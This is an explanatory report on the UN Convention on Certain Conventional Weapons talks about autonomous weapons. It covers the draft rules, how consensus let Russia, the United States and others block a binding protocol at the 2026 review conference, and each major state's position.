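# The Military Powers Opposing a Binding Treaty on Autonomous Weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

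## The weapons, the convention and the treaty that most states want

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. More than half of its parties now back negotiations on new rules. A handful of military powers oppose negotiations, and they can block them because the convention works by consensus. The latest round of talks ended on 21 November 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status unsettled.

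### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines autonomous weapons, but the working descriptions differ little. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, gives the common description of them as systems that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

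An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, which distinguishes it from remotely piloted drones and from software that recommends targets. With the American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, a crew on the ground watches the video feed, picks the target and fires the missile. Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza, only recommends targets. According to the Israeli magazine +972, which revealed it in 2024, Lavender marked people as suspected militants and officers then decided on the strikes, though the army disputes parts of that account. With software of this kind, a human still orders the attack, however hasty the approval. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries its own warhead, is an autonomous weapon that armies have had since the 1990s. Its operators launch it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar and explodes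 without anyone having chosen that particular target or ordered the attack on it.

The spread of newer autonomous weapons is harder to establish. An Associated Press report, AsiaOne's *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), cites activists who say drones have struck independently in a few instances in Ukraine and the Middle East but have not been rolled out widely. In its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that acts as a guardian of the laws of war, describes the development and use of such weapons as already widespread.

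The definition determines what a treaty would cover, so diplomats have fought over single words. According to Bruun and colleagues, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the term "lethal" autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), while most states wanted to drop "lethal" because they feared it would exclude weapons that only injure people or damage objects. The compromise keeps the word but adds that a system still counts even if someone can use it without killing. India, Japan and Singapore also wanted the description to include the word "identify", partly to exclude ordinary guided missiles.

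In September 2026 the chair of the talks made two further points, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. Whether a system fits the description depends on what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. A system still fits if its users specify only a category of targets and it selects the individual objects itself. The chair distinguished this from cases where the attackers have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. On that reading, the description covers a Harpy searching for any radar of a certain type but not a missile that a gunner fires at one chosen tank.

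### How the convention works

The CCW, which dates from the early 1980s, is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, and separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Treaty supporters' favorite precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, because states agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers widely. A treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally become the sixth protocol, and fourteen states submitted a draft under that name in 2023.

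The convention has 128 parties, which normally meet once a year to settle the calendar and the budget. These meetings can be perfunctory. The 2025 meeting, which lasted 31 minutes according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, set the dates for the following year. The parties make larger decisions at review conferences every five years, most recently in 2016, 2021 and 2026. One committee at these conferences considers proposals for additional protocols.

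The 2016 review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, which has led the work on autonomous weapons since 2017. The group may act only within the mandate the parties give it. For 2024 to 2026, they told it to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its ...". Delegates could therefore draft the contents of a possible treaty without conceding that there would be one.

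The parties decide by consensus, without a vote, so a formal objection from any one of them is enough to stop a decision, including one to start negotiating.

### Three rules that every attack must meet

Autonomous weapons fall under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, with or without a new treaty. Three of its rules come up in every session.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. Attackers also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, an attacker must check the target, choose the weapon and the moment that endanger civilians least, and call off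 the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

All three depend on facts that change. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to carrying passengers. The bus can be a lawful target only while the soldiers are aboard. A pilot watching the road may notice the change, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge in advance whether an object will be a lawful target, possibly before anyone has seen it.

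### What the treaty would contain

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier approach", which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the rest. The most developed version is the "rolling text", a draft that the GGE's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced in 2024 and kept revising until September 2026.

In the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the prohibitions cover the use of systems

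- that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason;
- whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires.

The same version also forbids using LAWS to attack civilians and says that states shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that cannot comply with IHL.

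Much of the draft restated existing law and applied it to LAWS, as Human Rights Watch, the New York-based advocacy group, complained to the GGE. The group asked for two prohibitions specific to the technology, one on systems that target people and the other on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. It sought the second because, under the draft, states were to ensure control, but a lack of it was not grounds for a ban.

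The ICRC also wants the ban on targeting people, and has drafted it to include any system that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact". Its main reason is that it finds it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. The lack of this ban is probably the largest gap between the rolling text and what its supporters want. A treaty that copied the text would allow a machine that targets soldiers, as long as its users could show that it did so lawfully.

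For every system that escapes prohibition, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The chair chose the phrase to bridge a dispute. Some states wanted "meaningful human control", a standard which, in the reading of Bruun and colleagues, implies constant and analytical human decisions. Others held that the human part depends on the circumstances of use. The measures listed under the phrase are more concrete than the phrase is. Under the December 2025 text, states should

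- keep each system under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the system can make on its own;
- prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it operates;
- make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself;
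- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

These measures do not require a person to approve each strike. For a weapon like the Harpy, they would roughly mean that the operators set the search area and flight time, know which other radars are working there, and can end the mission. The ICRC would tighten the last measure by allowing autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This would rule out attacking the bus, whatever it was carrying. The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 had no such restriction.

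Under further provisions, states should review the legality of new systems, test them in realistic conditions and train the operators before an attack, and investigate incidents afterwards. People and states remain responsible throughout, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

In the last week of talks, the chair removed the text's paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained why in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. France's delegate reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

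The GGE adopted its final report by consensus at a session that opened on 4 September and ran past midnight. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what had been removed from the text by then: the references to design and development, the mention of ethical considerations, and every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier drafts required these four properties, the December 2025 version did not, the July 2026 draft restored them, and the final report dropped them again. Their removal matters because the ICRC relies on them to give practical meaning to the rule against weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate.

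The description of the weapons, the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL, and the requirement of human involvement survived, but even their wording may have changed. On 1 September Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged delegates to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". When the chair presented the finished report a week later, he spoke of "control and human judgment".

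### Who is asking for it

The most prominent advocates of a treaty are the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC. In 2023 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to conclude negotiations on a legally binding instrument by 2026. When the two renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, states had not yet agreed to negotiate and the deadline was out of reach. They asked states to agree to negotiations at the November review conference, and the ICRC proposed holding them in 2027.

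Government support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 parties to the CCW declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later the figure was 76 states, according to a Stop Killer Robots count cited by Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were CCW parties, a small majority of the convention's 128. These states do not necessarily all want a treaty, because the 2025 declaration did not specify whether the new instrument should be legally binding. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots also gives a figure of 130 countries, which AsiaOne repeats, but it refers to support for new international rules in general.

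Much of the public reporting on the treaty's opponents comes from campaigners for the treaty, including Stop Killer Robots, an international alliance of campaign groups, and Human Rights Watch, one of its cofounders. Reaching Critical Will, which publishes the most detailed accounts of the sessions, is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which also campaigns for a treaty. Even Bruun and colleagues, who do not campaign, cite its reports for some details of what delegations said. The campaigners have an incentive to make the opponents look bad, so their judgements about motives deserve more caution than their records of who objected to which word.

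Those records can sometimes be compared with the UN's transcripts, which are unofficial and full of speech-recognition errors but impartial. The two sources broadly agree about the cuts to the final report. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria's delegate complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations". Austria, however, is one of the treaty's leading sponsors.

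The United States and Russia have been the main opponents of a binding treaty. Israel has also opposed one, as have India, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Turkey at various times.

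## How a few states can stop a treaty under consensus

In a body that works by consensus, a few states can use the need for general agreement to block a decision that most members want. They rarely need a formal veto. A delegation tells the chair that it cannot accept a word, the chair looks for a weaker one, and no objections remain when the text comes up for adoption. The official record then shows unanimous agreement, so most of the evidence about who blocked what comes from people who were in the room or spoke to someone who was.

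Opponents of a treaty have blocked in four ways at the CCW:

- They refuse a negotiating mandate, so that the expert group may talk about a treaty but not write one.
- They weaken the text until it mostly restates existing law.
- They dispute procedure, such as the agenda or the right of observers to speak, and use up time meant for substance.
- They defer the decision to a later meeting, usually by renewing the same group with a slightly different mandate.

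### From the first talks to the mandate of 2023

The mandate for the informal talks in 2014 was only "to discuss the questions related to" the technology, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two more rounds followed in 2015 and 2016 before the parties set up the expert group.

The refusal to negotiate became public in August 2018, when Austria, Brazil and Chile asked for a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The United States and Russia were among the states that refused, and the group could recommend only more discussion. At a later session, apparently in 2019, both countries objected to wording that named human control as a critical issue for the talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Russia also objected to the vague and very broad suggestion that the group might one day develop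 parts of a "normative and operational framework".

The parties had their next chance to start negotiations at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but did not take it. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, listed the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel as opponents. Campaigners mostly blamed the United States and Russia, as in Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*. Instead of giving the group a mandate to negotiate, the parties instructed it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The group's last session under that instruction, in July 2022, ended with a report that contained no prohibitions, regulations or other measures, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*. The parties would nonetheless settle on the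 verb "elaborate" again in 2026.

Russia's procedural objections also date from 2022. At the March session, weeks after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and resisted opening the meeting. After two days of deadlock, the Brazilian chair switched the talks to an informal format. That ended the recording and live stream, and Russia blocked a request to keep the stream running, according to Stop Killer Robots.

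Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 2* gives the other delegations' replies. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions barring Russian officials. The United Kingdom said that COVID rules had kept its own delegation away from the 2021 review conference, and that it had not held up the conference because of this. Both reports come from campaigners, but they agree with each other.

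From 2023 on, Russia's objections concerned observers, which at the CCW include campaign groups, the ICRC and the European Union. After Russia objected to their participation, the November 2023 annual meeting took place entirely in informal mode and the parties negotiated the outcome document behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later, Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 4*. Varella adds that Russia has done the same in other disarmament bodies, so it may object to observers whatever the subject, and not only to hinder a treaty on autonomous weapons.

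By 2025 the disputes had made it hard to find anyone willing to run the next review conference. The Eastern European states gave up their right to nominate its president, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the post.

The closed meeting of November 2023 produced the mandate under which the group worked until 2026, which was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch diplomat called it a "carefully crafted formula". Each side could cite part of the mandate, because the group was to take into account both "the example of existing Protocols", which are binding, and "other options", which need not be binding. Treaty supporters got three years of drafting, and opponents postponed the question of legal force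 until the review conference.

### The expert report of September 2026

The group's final report lost much of its content without anyone rejecting it. The group deleted the references to design, ethics, predictability and explainability, and narrowed the text from international law as a whole to IHL, which applies only in armed conflict. That change removed human rights law, which also limits what police may do with such a weapon.

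Human Rights Watch attributes the changes to "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not specify which government sought which deletion. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, also describes the two powers as gradually weakening the text in September. The evidence is enough to conclude that both demanded cuts, but not to identify which of them wanted the word "ethical" removed.

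The agreed elements have more substance than some of the criticism implies. They keep the rolling text's measures on the chain of command, the limits on an attack and the means of stopping a system. Under them, states should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily, according to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

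But the ICRC objected that the group had failed to agree on the substance of any new prohibition and had fallen back on general principles of IHL. It said a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but was left out of the final text.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Negotiations on the next mandate began from a much stronger draft. On 23 October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" and finish it by 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) called the proposal a test of the convention's credibility. Seven states wanted a protocol within a year, while the United States proposed a non-binding document on a longer timetable.

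The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over procedure. Diplomats had warned that Russia would object to the long-standing practice of letting observers, including the European Union, speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*. Russia then blocked the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, according to 日本時事新聞. The debate on autonomous weapons still went ahead. Pakistan was already speaking on the mandate on Tuesday, and a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal early in the week.

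The drafting took place in closed meetings. Løvold gives the fullest account of how the wording changed, and the sequence below relies mainly on it, except in the first and last rows.

| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | negotiate | a "draft protocol" |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
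| Friday, afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday, into the night | negotiate | a "protocol" |
| Later that night | negotiate | an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol" |
| Later still | negotiate | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
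| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The important change to the text was the removal of the word "protocol". A protocol is binding, whereas an instrument can be a treaty, a declaration or a manual of good practice. Before the last round of objections, the presumption of a protocol had also gone, so the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty. The term "framework protocol" seems to have puzzled delegates, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty.

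At about two in the morning, Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The objection to the second phrase seems odd, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions". The verb is more ambiguous than the dispute suggests. In 2019 Russia sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a binding treaty. Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, however, the cybercrime committee had a convention as its stated goal.

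Other reporting supports parts of this account. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), describes a draft seen on Friday that would have had states "progressively develop further rules", which matches the language Løvold reports for that afternoon. However, Reuters read its draft as putting off binding rules, so the two may have had different versions. Reuters also reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday to raise objections and propose minor amendments. The Guardian blamed Russian objections for the failure of the all-night session, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

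The American role is less clear. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, and Reuters reported that delegates from both huddled around the chair as the deadline approached. But Russia made every objection to a specific word that Løvold attributes to a single delegation. The United States had said openly that it wanted a non-binding text, and because one country's objection can block consensus, it probably benefited from Russian resistance without having to resist as much itself.

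The final mandate has the following terms, as 日本時事新聞 reports them from the official final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11:

- The expert group is to produce an instrument by consensus, again without prejudging its nature. It should spell out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should put that law into practice.
- The group will also consider whether the law needs codification or further development.
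- It meets for ten days a year. The 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.
- The chair briefs the parties' annual meeting in November 2027, and the group submits its report to the 2028 meeting.
- In that report the group recommends the instrument's legal nature and form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said it put the problem off for two more years. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports both reactions. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

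Nakamitsu's view has some support. Under the 2023 mandate the group could only list what an instrument might contain, and now it must write the instrument. The parties endorsed the September elements as the basis and set a date and a body for deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. But that body also works by consensus. If Russia or the United States still opposes a protocol in 2028, it can block a recommendation for one by declining to join, so the campaigners are closer to the truth on the point that matters most to them. In September 2025 the British advocacy group Article 36 wrote in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that some state would likely veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument. Both parts of that forecast were close to what happened.

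### Whether consensus is to blame

Many treaty supporters blame the consensus rule as much as they blame the states that use it. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, said consensus had led to "an empty agreement", according to Løvold. The CCW's record gives this view some support, as the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

Defenders of consensus answer that a treaty without the states that have the weapons changes little. Japan made this case to the UN in 2024. According to a summary by 日本時事新聞, the government argued that rules work only if states make them by consensus and all relevant countries take part, including those with advanced technology. The newspaper itself adds that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated.

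Consensus has also protected treaty supporters. In 2011 the United States and other military powers wanted a CCW protocol to regulate cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones. A separate treaty had banned these weapons outright three years earlier. More than fifty states, most of them supporters of the ban, refused the weaker protocol, and it failed.

The weak point in the defence of consensus is that it does not bring the military powers into a treaty, because joining a protocol is optional. Only 111 of the convention's 128 parties have joined even the uncontroversial ban on blinding lasers. Russia could therefore let other states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and stay out of it. Consensus gives Russia a say over rules that other states would accept for themselves. Opponents presumably use it because a treaty would affect them even if they did not join, by making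 the weapons less respectable and restricting their allies.

Consensus can still produce a ban if the opposing powers change their minds. In 1995, the United States dropped its opposition to banning blinding lasers shortly before the parties adopted the protocol that banned them. Under consensus, the outcome depends on the most reluctant government, and two of the most powerful governments are reluctant to accept a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

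### Routes outside the convention

Critics of consensus point to two treaties that states made after the CCW had failed to deliver a ban. Canada led the process behind the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines, and Norway led the one behind the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. In both cases, governments that wanted a ban negotiated it among themselves, and others could join later. About 160 states are parties to the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China are not.

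It is disputed whether these treaties changed anything for the states outside them, and the evidence from landmines is mixed. The United States used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, although that restraint began before the treaty existed. It then supplied such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid huge numbers of anti-personnel mines there. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia. The claim that such treaties change little is too strong as a general rule, but defenders of consensus would predict withdrawals by countries whose likely enemy stayed out.

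The other route is the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, so its sponsors took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, negotiated in talks that the Assembly set up, is a less encouraging precedent because no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

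The Assembly has already discussed autonomous weapons, including at informal consultations in New York in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states voted there for a resolution calling on the CCW to hold negotiations, so the vote is weak evidence of how many would join talks elsewhere. Some of those states value the Geneva process because the military powers take part in it.

Løvold concluded from the November outcome that states serious about new rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Brazil, one of the seven sponsors of the one-year proposal, had been more cautious on the last scheduled day. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters. The new mandate makes it harder to recruit governments for an outside process, because hesitant ones can now point to the expert group's meeting due in March and say they would rather wait for the 2028 report.

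## Which states oppose a treaty, and how firmly

When the review conference opened, Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots said about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). Midway through the week, the campaign counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters counted around 100, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. If all 98 are parties to the convention, about thirty other parties had not asked for a treaty, and only some of those openly oppose one.

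Russia, the United States and Israel reject any binding outcome. India will join talks as long as the legal form of the result stays open, so that it can decide later whether to accept obligations. The United Kingdom and South Korea probably share India's position, though both seem to prefer a non-binding text. China is the most likely example of a third position, which is to call for a treaty but define the banned weapons so narrowly that no army would have to give anything up.

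Campaigners' older lists help to show which states have changed position. After each of the expert group's two sessions in 2018, in April and August, Stop Killer Robots named the states that had explicitly rejected negotiations. Israel, Russia and the United States were on both lists. France and the United Kingdom were only on the April list, and Australia and South Korea were only on the August list. India was on neither. Human Rights Watch surveyed the positions of 97 countries in 2020 and found that thirty wanted a ban, including China but not the United States, Russia, Israel, India, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

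### Russia, the United States and Israel

At the September 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said the country's position was unchanged. Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and it saw "big advantages" in them. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It also wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Two months later Russia accepted a mandate to write an instrument, a small concession because it can still refuse a binding instrument in 2028.

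The United States has also kept the same position on a treaty since 2018, but its diplomacy has changed. The Biden administration proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 and voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, while the Trump administration has voted against them. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites a Guardian report from before the conference that Washington largely favoured leaving controls to individual states. Asked about the proposal for a protocol by 2028, a State Department spokesman told Løvold that the department did not comment on ongoing negotiations.

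Diplomats in the November talks told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering and not working in good faith, whereas the American delegates were looking for a statement that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The two powers differ more in method than in aim, but the difference could matter in 2028 because other governments can bargain with a delegation that wants an agreed text.

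Israel's position is harder to place, and its votes are the best evidence of it. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) lists Israel with the United States and Russia among the military nations that oppose a binding agreement on the grounds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Israel abstained in the General Assembly in 2023 and 2024, then voted against in 2025 and 2026. Its opposition therefore seems to have hardened, although it had already rejected negotiations in 2018. The United States also switched to voting against in 2025, so Israel may simply have followed its ally.

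### India, the United Kingdom and South Korea

India's votes have changed the most. It voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted in favour in 2025. *India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN, makes clear that the vote in favour did not signal support for a treaty. India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, called the CCW the appropriate forum and stressed that the expert group was drafting elements by consensus "without prejudging its nature". It also abstained on a paragraph of the preamble, saying that human rights law was outside the committee's remit.

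In the same document, India says more about the kind of rules it favours for landmines. It abstained on the resolution supporting the mine ban treaty, but it belongs to the CCW protocol that restricts mines without banning them. It praised that protocol for taking account of the defence needs of states, "especially those with long borders". India might accept a protocol on autonomous weapons with a similar balance, though it has not said so.

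The United Kingdom argued for years that existing law was enough, but it did not repeat this in its September 2026 statement. The British delegate welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a new mandate that "can command broad support" and preserve the consensus, but did not mention the legal form of an agreement. The omission could mean that the UK's position was changing, or that the delegate was being tactful. The UK did not join the fifty states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. At the conference, it was among the countries that advocated a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

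The Guardian puts South Korea in the same group, along with Japan and Turkey. In 2018 South Korea rejected negotiations outright. Since then it has voted for the Assembly's resolutions, and in 2023 it joined the United States, the United Kingdom and others in submitting draft articles that restated existing law without committing anyone to a treaty. Its opposition seems to have softened, but a single second-hand report is weak evidence of its position in November.

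No account of the final night describes the United Kingdom or South Korea rejecting wording that Russia and the United States would have accepted. Preferring a non-binding text is weaker opposition than being ready to block a binding one. Whether these two governments would block a protocol on their own is unknown, because Russia has always objected first.

### China

In April 2018 China told the CCW that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Human Rights Watch counted China among the thirty supporters of a ban, but noted that China wanted to leave development and production legal.

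China's definition narrows the ban much further. In a working paper of 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the whole of its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target;
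- it learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what humans expected.

On the natural reading, China's proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, if only because it would endanger the army's own troops. The Harpy would remain legal, since it hunts one type of target and does not learn. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, and its proposal would not have required it to give them up.

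More recent evidence suggests that China may be more open to a treaty. In September 2026, the Chinese delegate expressed support for "continuous development of rules" within the convention and for a mutually acceptable mandate reached through "consensus-based negotiations". China also joined the consensus on the expert group's elements. Their description of LAWS includes systems that a person can switch off and systems that do not learn, but it sets only the scope of the rules, not what they prohibit. In November, China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to the Guardian's report in Bot Mutiny.

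If China's stated willingness was sincere, it is now closer to the treaty's supporters than to the United States. There is reason to doubt its sincerity, because China risked very little by expressing willingness while Russia was almost certain to object, and it had abstained on the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2025. It could also accept a protocol and then insist that its own five characteristics define the prohibited weapons, with light regulation for everything else. A better test would be whether China agrees to prohibit or restrict a weapon it already has, but no draft has yet required it to make that choice.

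### What the General Assembly votes show

The table shows votes in the full Assembly for 2023 to 2025. For 2026, it shows the 29 October vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (committee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For, against, abstaining | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163–5–9 |
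| United States | for | for | against | against |
| Russia | against | against | against | against |
| Israel | abstained | abstained | against | against |
| India | against | abstained | for | not against |
| United Kingdom | for | for | for | not against |
| South Korea | for | for | for | not against |

The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against in October 2026, Løvold reports. The same five and Burundi had voted against in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, Turkey and Poland were among those that abstained in the 2025 vote.

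A vote in favour is weak evidence that a state wants a treaty, because none of these resolutions opened negotiations. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views for a report, as CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* describes. The following year it mandated talks in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 text was the strongest, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". But the Assembly cannot instruct the CCW, and "an instrument" need not be binding.

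The United States is the clearest example of a state that voted for the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 while opposing a treaty. In September 2025 only 42 states were ready to negotiate on the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), yet 164 voted for the General Assembly resolution that December. The gap is partly because the General Assembly has 193 members and the CCW only 128 parties, but probably mostly because the resolution called for so little.

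Small changes in the totals mean even less, because they depend on which states are present to vote. The 2023 resolution received 164 votes in committee and 152 in the full Assembly. In 2024 the total rose from 161 to 166 between the two stages because five states that had not voted for the text in committee added their support, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. In 2025 it rose from 156, the figure in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), to 164. The committee totals of 164, 161, 156 and 163 are the fairest comparison across the four years. They barely changed while the request grew from a report to negotiations. This counts in the supporters' favour, since one would expect a stronger text to lose votes.

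The United States' switch to voting against the resolution in December 2025 may reflect a general dislike of UN disarmament resolutions as much as its views on autonomous weapons. On the same day, it also opposed texts on military AI, a nuclear-free Middle East and an arms race in outer space. Only Israel joined it in opposing the outer space text.

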